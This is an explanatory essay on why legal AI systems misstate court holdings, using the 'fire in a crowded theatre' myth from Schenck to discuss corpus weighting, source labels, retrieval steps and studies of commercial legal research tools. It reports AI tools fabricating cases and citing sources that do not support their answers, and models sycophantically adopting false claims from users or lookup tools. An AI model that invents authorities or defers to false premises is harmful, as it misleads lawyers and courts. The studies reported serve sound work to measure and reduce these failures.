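Henderson and colleagues included two Reddit legal advice forums because they wanted questions and answers in plain English. To reduce the risk of teaching a model bad advice, they removed posts with profanity and kept only those with at least one answer that had a net score above 8. But upvotes measure what readers liked, so a high-scoring answer may still repeat the theatre slogan. The researchers added the casebooks because legal knowledge is hard to extract from individual decisions.

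The corpus also contains court filings, including briefs in which each side argues its own case. The collection of docket entries and filings from CourtListener is almost 90% as large as the collection of opinions. A developer who gave everything from CourtListener a high weight would therefore train the model more heavily on the losing side's arguments as well as on the court's ruling.

Chalkidis and colleagues were stricter and excluded 284,000 legal web pages from C4 (340 million tokens) because such pages "do not represent factual legal knowledge". The pages would have made up less than 2% of the group's corpus, LexFiles. The researchers also dropped American decisions from before 1965 to avoid badly outdated legal standards. That rule keeps *Brandenburg* but removes *Schenck*, so a model trained only on LexFiles would learn about the 1919 case from later judges' descriptions.

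LexFiles also shows that weighting by source can reduce the influence of American opinions. To balance the corpus, its sampling rule raises each source's share to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 100%. American court decisions make up 59.2% of the text, but only 34.7% of the sample when α is 0.5 and 17.5% when α is 0.2. The share of European Court of Human Rights decisions rises from 0.4% to 2.9% when α is 0.5 and 6.5% when α is 0.2. This is sensible for a multinational corpus, but a developer who cared about American holdings would want to increase the share of American decisions.

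The KL3M corpus selects documents by their copyright and contract terms. American court opinions qualify because nobody can own the law, while most law firm blogs would presumably fail because the firms own the text. The test doesn't consider accuracy, so it would exclude accurate blog posts along with those that misstate holdings. It also excludes Wikipedia, whose licence imposes conditions on reuse, and explains the choice of a 1910 dictionary over a recent one. KL3M is still useful for weighting because it records each document's source, licence and original file. Developers need such records to give different sources different weights.

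There is little evidence on how these choices affect accuracy about holdings. Henderson and colleagues trained a BERT model, an early type of language model, on their corpus. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that this model did not outperform one trained only on case law, probably because the corpus was so varied. This is a point in favour of opinions, but the tests did not measure whether either model repeated common misstatements, and both models are now old.

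### Labelling each document with its source

Labelling documents by source is easier than weighting them, because a web crawl already records each page's address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo, which puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of each document for the first 90% of training. The model isn't trained to predict the name. The last 10% of training leaves the names out so that the model also works on unlabelled text. Without that final stage, the average score on unlabelled tests fell from 56.7% to 50.3%.

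With this method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched a standard model trained on 50% more text. Models ranging from 600 million to 8 billion parameters also improved.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, but labels for topic or rough quality level gave no speed-up. The paper could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because it used different training text and a different test program. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-grained quality scores do help, but using them together with addresses was no better than using just one.

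| Study | Training | Label | Average score without label | With label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Domain name | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Full address | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| Fan, Hashemi and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Full address | 46.7 | 47.7 |
| Fan, Hashemi and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Fine-grained quality score | 46.7 | 47.3 |

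These experiments measured how fast the models learned and how well they did on general benchmarks. None tested whether a model rejects a false claim from an unreliable source. The gains could come from something unrelated to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7. The model apparently benefits from knowing which pages come from the same site, whatever the site's name.

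Of Gao and colleagues' ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing for false beliefs. The labelled model scored 38.5% and the standard model 35.2%, a difference of about 27 of the test's 817 questions. These scores come from a single training run of each model, and a standard model trained on more text scored 37.8%.

Models trained with labels learn that different sites contain different kinds of text. Gao and colleagues asked their model common-sense questions without giving it worked examples. It answered 54.7% correctly with no label, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. A legal model might similarly give the real holding of *Schenck* after a court's address and the slogan after a blog's address. That would help a developer who adds the court's address to every legal question, but we still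 wouldn't know what the model would answer without an address.

Short questions, such as "What did *Schenck* hold?", could be a particular problem. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found an advantage of 1.1 points when each test question came with five worked examples, but only 0.2 points when it came alone. They connect this with *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages with random grammars. By their account, labels helped in that study only when the prompt was long enough to reveal which grammar it came from, and could do harm when the prompt was short.

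### Whether models learn which source to trust

One experiment tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random strings. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of these strings (for example, that "xyz" means Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags. One tag, the reliable one, appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other appeared only on definitions that did not.

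In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions without questions to check them against. All of the new definitions were correct, but the model later answered questions better when a definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters.

A model that relies more on one source can also learn more of that source's errors. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true definitions from the unreliable one. This supports the earlier concern that a rare error on a mostly reliable site is especially dangerous.

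The effect weakened as the batches grew, although larger batches also made the model perform worse overall. In one test, the model learned definitions with a completely new tag better than those with the reliable tag, a result the researchers could not explain.

Slocum and colleagues later found that the apparent credibility of a source made little difference, and they named the earlier work as a contrast. Several differences in design might explain the conflict:

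- The tags had a track record in the training text, because the answers confirmed one and contradicted the other. Slocum and colleagues changed the people and institutions named in the documents, and nothing in their training text showed whether those names were reliable.
- A tag was an identical string at the start of every definition. An institution's name appears in different places, among many other words.
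- Slocum and colleagues used up to 40,000 documents per false fact, all in agreement. That much repetition may convince a model whatever the source, and hide an effect as small as the one from the tags.

These explanations are guesses until someone tests them by varying one feature at a time. Later work gives some support to the idea that a bare label is too weak. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false can come to believe the claim. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* adds that this happened even when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections helped more, but the models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average. In an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong,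 gabeorosan found that naming a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who called the text false, reduced belief more than a plain denial did.

Models can take a source's credibility into account when the documents are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models clearly favored more credible sources when a prompt contained conflicting information, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) checks whether a model avoids using an untrustworthy source in its prompt. But comparing two documents in a prompt is a different task from learning from millions of documents one at a time during training.

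For holdings, a track record could even lead a model to trust the wrong sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could judge a source only by whether it agreed with the rest of the model's training text. They warn that common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent. If most pages about *Schenck* repeat the slogan, they agree with one another, and an accurate page looks inconsistent. Courts would presumably earn a good record across thousands of less mythologised cases, but nobody has tested whether that record would outweigh the repeated slogan.

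### Sites, documents or claims

The simplest way for a developer to favour court opinions is to weight whole sites, but this works badly for law. FindLaw, for example, hosts court opinions, articles about the law and a directory that promotes lawyers. A single weight for FindLaw would apply equally to Holmes's opinion in *Schenck* and to the article that drops the word "falsely" from it.

Weighting documents avoids that problem, and a developer can split a decision so that the majority opinion gets a higher weight than the dissent. Otherwise, a high weight on *Burnet* would amplify Brandeis's dissent along with the ruling. Overruled decisions are harder to weight. *House v. Mayo* is excellent evidence of what the Supreme Court decided in 1945, but *Hohn* overruled it on one point, so it is a poor guide to current law there. Lowering its weight makes a model less likely to repeat the old rule,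 but also less likely to learn that the rule existed. It would be better to keep the opinion and give *Hohn* more weight. Weighting opinions does not correct errors that begin in the opinions themselves.

The worked example also assumed that each opinion states its holding in a form as easy to learn as the blog's false version, which judges seldom do. Suppose an opinion has 5,000 tokens and states its holding once, while a casebook explains the same holding in 200 tokens. Four extra copies of the opinion add 20,000 tokens, while four of the casebook passage add 800. Both add four statements of the holding, and the casebook's are probably clearer. Gu and colleagues similarly found that adding more compact rewrites of facts to the training text helped models learn many more of them.

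Good commentary therefore deserves a high weight too, even if it isn't perfect. Repeating a source lowers the share of false statements in a corpus whenever the source's own false share is below the corpus average. Suppose 150 of the 500 statements in the worked example come from legal encyclopedias, and 50 of those 150 are false. Counting the encyclopedias five times, while leaving the opinions at a weight of 1, changes the totals to 500 false statements and 600 true ones, so the false share falls from 60% to 45%. To set weights this way, the developer needs a measured error rate for each type of source, which the survey of legal pages described earlier can also provide.

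Weights for individual claims are the most precise. The loss is a sum over tokens, so a developer can lower the weight of one bad sentence without changing the rest of the page. This requires a checker to judge each sentence. A developer with a perfect checker would delete the false sentences, so weights are more useful when the checker can only estimate the chance that a sentence is true. Suppose it gives the 300 false statements an average 30% chance of being true and the 200 true ones an average 80% chance. If the developer uses those chances as weights, the false statements count as 90 and the true ones as 160, so the false share is 36%, nearly as low as with five copies of every opinion.

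## Looking up the opinion when the question is asked

A developer can also leave the training text alone and give the model the court's opinion when someone asks about the case. This is called retrieval. Its large advantage over filtering and weighting is that one copy of the opinion in the prompt may be enough, however many blogs in the training text misstated the case. It also works on a model that someone else trained. But the system has to find the right opinion, rely on the right part of it, and account for what later courts did, and commercial products have failed at each of these.

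### Six steps for one question

Suppose a user asks, "Didn't the Supreme Court hold that you can't shout 'fire' in a crowded theatre?" A system that looks up the answer should take six steps.

1. **Identify the case.** The user hasn't named it. A search of Supreme Court opinions for "fire in a crowded theatre" can find Justice Douglas's concurrence in *Brandenburg* but not *Schenck*, because Holmes didn't write "crowded". A system that skips this step and takes the first match may answer from the wrong case.
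2. **Fetch the opinion.** It should come from a court or a case law database, and the system should separate it from the syllabus. Without this step the model answers from memory, and the slogan may be what it remembers.
3. **Find the passage that decides the question.** Search software often ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, which would put the theatre sentence first. The passage that decided the case is the one about "a clear and present danger", together with the order affirming the convictions. A system that skips this step can produce the popular myth with a perfect citation.
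4. **Check later treatment.** The majority in *Brandenburg* replaced the *Schenck* test without naming the case, so a search for a decision that overruled *Schenck* by name will miss it. Without this step, the user gets the law of 1919.
5. **Answer with a quotation.** An ordinary program can compare the quotation with the fetched text, character by character. Without that comparison, the model may drop "falsely" again.
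6. **Decline if the passage is missing.** If the database has only an excerpt with the theatre line, the system should report that it couldn't find the holding. Otherwise the model will probably present the excerpt as the holding.

A good answer would begin with "no" and explain that the Court upheld convictions over leaflets meant to obstruct the wartime draft, that Holmes mentioned a man *falsely* shouting fire as an illustration, and that a stricter test has applied since 1969.

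The fifth step takes the least effort, but lawyers still skip it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes *Cork v Smith*, in which a junior solicitor used AI to research a point of insolvency law. The AI made up text for rule 12.37(5) of the English insolvency rules. Comparing that text with the published rules would have exposed the error. But the comparison shows only that the words are in the document, so Holmes's theatre line would pass.

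### How commercial products did

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this approach in *Hallucination-Free?*. They tested Lexis+ AI, whose maker, LexisNexis, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they couldn't pick the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 concerned changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and marked every answer by hand. Another marker independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed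 with the original marks 85.4% of the time (kappa 0.77).

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is false about the law or "misgrounded," meaning that it gets the law right but cites a source that doesn't support it. In the paper's example, someone asks whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes, under *Obergefell v. Hodges*" is correct and grounded. "Yes, under *Miranda v. Arizona*" is misgrounded because the answer is correct but *Miranda* is about police questioning. A correct answer with no citation counts as incomplete, as does a refusal.

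A misgrounded answer is easy to overlook because it answers the user's legal question correctly. But if a lawyer copies the citation into a brief, the brief will misstate what *Miranda* held.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 19% |

All three did better than GPT-4, but Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low mainly because it left questions unanswered. Excluding incomplete answers, about half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

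Many of the errors were misstated holdings. Westlaw's product described the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* (2014) as treating a lender's recovery of collateral as a return of part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite. For *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), it attributed the defendant company's announced policy to the court. Lexis+ AI presented the rule of a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled it.

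The products display the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could often work out what caused a hallucination. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's product often retrieved a relevant document but misread it, which a better search engine wouldn't fix.

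Checking later treatment badly can be worse than not checking it. Westlaw's product, when asked about a doctrine of equity, stated an exception without a citation. The wording came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the product wrote its answer first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the product removed the citation but kept the bad law, and the user had no way to trace it.

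A lawyer can't use the rates of 17 to 33% to estimate how often the tools will get an ordinary question wrong, because the researchers chose difficult questions on purpose. The rates are also from early 2024, and the companies have changed their products since. Research papers from 2026 still cite these rates as the evidence on commercial tools.

Some newer examples suggest that the problem persists. Demir cites an October 2026 federal court order about someone who copied legal points from a Westlaw AI tool into court filings and admitted not checking them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Neither example gives an error rate that could replace the 2024 figures.

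### Changing the search and the model separately

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares search methods using eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems with known parts. Outsiders can't make this comparison with a commercial product because they can't swap its search engine. Each of the eight systems combined one of four language models with one of two search methods, BM25, which matches keywords, or E5, which matches meaning. The 317 questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code.

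The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% (GPT-5 with keyword search, on the civil code) to 48.3% (a small Llama model with E5, on the GDPR). Changing only the search method, from keyword search to E5, raised GPT-5's rate on the GDPR from 20.1% to 36.2%. The same change lowered the Llama model's rate on the civil code, so neither method was best in every case.

Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. GPT-5 with keyword search gave 14 faulty answers on the civil code, and 11 of them had just one. A reader who checks only two or three sentences could easily miss that claim.

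Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from a legal expert. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim in 30.8% of its answers to false-premise questions, about twice its rate on general questions. The commercial products, by contrast, were most accurate on false-premise questions. A system that accepts a false premise may look up *Schenck* and then explain how its supposed ban on shouting "fire" applies to a stadium.

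The study tested questions about legislation rather than court decisions, and its models are now old. Its stricter measure, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts, is also hard to interpret. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-4 with E5 made an unsupported or contradicted claim in 4.2% of answers, but a contradicted claim in 18.3%. The second figure can't be higher than the first if both compare the same claims with the same evidence.

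Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the retrieved documents, whether or not those documents are right. By that standard, a model that repeats a blog's misstatement of *Schenck* has made no mistake. Magesh and colleagues instead required the answer to rest on law that governs the question, which is the better test for holdings.

### A case law database or the open web

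A case law database at least contains the opinions, but it usually contains other text too. Westlaw's product draws on the company's headnotes, and Alsbrook found that "painstaking specificity" had become a headnote for *Sprint*. A question about deposition notices could therefore retrieve the same error that appears on law firm blogs. A developer can reduce this risk by searching only the text of majority opinions when the question is what a court held.

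Ask Practical Law AI searches only secondary sources, all of them articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Good secondary sources don't guarantee a good answer either. The researchers received an answer saying that courts still judge abortion laws by the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles cited in the answer discussed the change, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

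Searching the open web can return the pages that caused the errors in the first place. A search about *Schenck* can return both Holmes's opinion and the FindLaw article that leaves out "falsely". Hagan and Al Haider's audit of Google, described earlier, covered ordinary search results rather than the sites that AI answers cite, but a model that answers from those results will be given the same low-quality pages.

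English courts have begun to see citations of nonexistent cases that may come from AI answers in web searches. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, a court document cited *Chapman v Tameside Hospital* as a 2018 Court of Appeal decision. No such decision exists, though there was a real county court case between the same parties in 2016. According to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the judge found that the false reference "can be 'recreated' through Google's AI Overview function", the summary that Google puts above its search results.

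Users may not realise they are reading AI output. ICLR's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* describes *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), in which a former solicitor cited about 25 cases that didn't exist. He denied using AI and said he had run a standard Google search. He might have copied an AI summary without recognising it as one, but his account doesn't establish that.

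A more serious example involved the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) sets out the facts from the High Court's judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). In April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. The written record of the decision referred three times to a case that does not exist, *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529. The boy's lawyers discovered this only after the CPS disclosed the record in October. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error didn't change the outcome.

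The Guardian reported on 3 November that it understood the reference had come from an AI response during an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

If the Guardian is right, an AI answer on the web included a false case. That case may not have come from a web page, because the model could have invented it while summarising accurate pages. The error is also a fabricated case rather than a misstated holding. But the second step, fetching the opinion, would have stopped it, because the opinion doesn't exist.

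Each time someone copies a citation without fetching the case, the error becomes harder to notice. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes an earlier CPS case in which two nonexistent authorities appeared in one document and a junior barrister copied them into another. The court had them in front of it when it considered whether to let the appeal proceed, but nobody noticed that they didn't exist.

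### When the retrieved text contradicts the model

A model that has learned the slogan from thousands of pages may still repeat it after retrieving *Schenck*, even though the opinion contradicts it. Magesh and colleagues warn that this can happen when a broad rule has exceptions, because the training text may contain far more about the rule than about the exception in the retrieved document. Demir and Canbaz also found models relying on prior knowledge when they were supposed to check a claim against an opinion.

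The opposite error is also possible. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a statement supporting a wrong answer, and varied the statement's supposed source. The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but did so more often when the source looked reliable or had a better stated record of accuracy.

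Lookup tool results were among the most persuasive sources. Most models adopted a wrong answer nearly as often when a user merely said that a tool had returned it, so they seem to be persuaded by the idea that somebody looked the answer up. In another test, the user and an outside source each supported a different wrong answer. Models that changed their answer usually sided with the source that looked more trustworthy.

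This is encouraging if the tool returns Holmes's opinion, since the model should often trust it over both the slogan and a user's false premise. But web search is also a lookup tool, so the model may trust a misstatement it finds there more than the same sentence from the user. A system should therefore label each document it passes to the model, for example as a majority opinion, a dissent or a law firm's blog. The experiment used short claims about general subjects, so it can't show how much these labels would help with court opinions.

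Making a model more sceptical of all sources could backfire, because a legal assistant might then discount the court's opinion as well as a blog that misstates it. In a test in which half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Instructions that made models less deferential to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

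### Does the authority license the claim?

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter test for legal answers, which checks whether each claim that could affect what a user does has "legal warrant". They write this as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The theatre slogan illustrates the five conditions that the authority has to meet.

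| Condition | "*Schenck* held that you can't shout 'fire' in a crowded theatre" |
|---|---|
| The authority exists | Yes |
| It supports the claim | Only in part, because Holmes wrote "falsely" |
| It applies in this jurisdiction and situation | Yes, for a question about American free speech law |
| It is current | No, *Brandenburg* replaced the test |
| It has the status that the answer gives it | No, the line is a dictum |

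The last condition is especially useful here, because it catches a dictum that a text-matching checker would approve.

In the paper's example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer could say yes and cite a real rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. But the next part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A test that checked only whether the citation was real and relevant would pass this wrong answer.

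Taranukhin and Shwartz also score what the system does when support is weak. It can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good response may combine several of these. An answer to a high-risk question that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for this part of the test. A system that refused every question would also score badly, because it would withhold information that the law supports.

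They tried the labels on 18 short answers to six questions, containing 42 pairs of claims and authorities. They wrote the answers themselves and designed the questions to make real, relevant citations misleading. The exercise shows that the labels can distinguish a real citation from a supported claim, but not how often actual systems confuse the two. Someone would also have to mark each authority's status, and identifying dicta requires the same judgement that human coders find difficult.

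### When to decline

Demir's test with missing holdings showed that models are poor at declining to answer when no option is right. The study also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions that had no right one, compared with 37.8% for the best text-generating model. But Jev also declined 26.2% of the questions that had a right answer, while every text-generating model declined fewer than 8%.

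For some purposes, combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option, and sent all other answers to a person.

| Share of all questions | Gemini alone | Gemini with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong holding cited | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Sent for review although the right holding was there | 3.0% | 12.7% |

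Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is *k* times as bad, the total harm per 100 questions, counted in unnecessary reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is better when *k* is above about 1.1. Demir knows of no measurement of *k* for legal research, but a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions, while an unnecessary review takes some of a lawyer's time. For most legal work, *k* is surely well above 1.1.

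The test gave the models a short list of holdings to choose from, which is easier than deciding whether a whole database contains an answer. A real system should also explain why it is declining to answer. If it can't find *Sprint*, it should say so, so that the user can look elsewhere. If someone asks what the *Santa Clara* opinion decided about corporations as persons, the system can find the opinion and should reply that the opinion doesn't decide that question.

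### Free tools for checking

Readers can do several of these steps themselves. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a free Citation Lookup page. A user pastes in a citation, and the page opens the case if CourtListener has it. If the user pastes in a longer passage, the page looks up only the first citation. Developers can use a related programming tool to check the citations in a whole brief against more than 18 million in CourtListener.

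The organisation also offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener, so they can fetch an opinion instead of relying on memory. It is building a free citator and testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to create. Until that is ready, Hicks recommends using commercial citators to find overturned decisions, though they also miss some.

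Citation Lookup would have failed to find the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, which should have alerted the lawyers. But CourtListener lookups also miss some real cases, as Liu and colleagues' test showed, so a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. If the lookup succeeds, it proves only that the case exists. Someone still has to read the opinion to see whether it supports the point, as Hicks makes clear, and Holmes's opinion in *Schenck* is only a few pages long.
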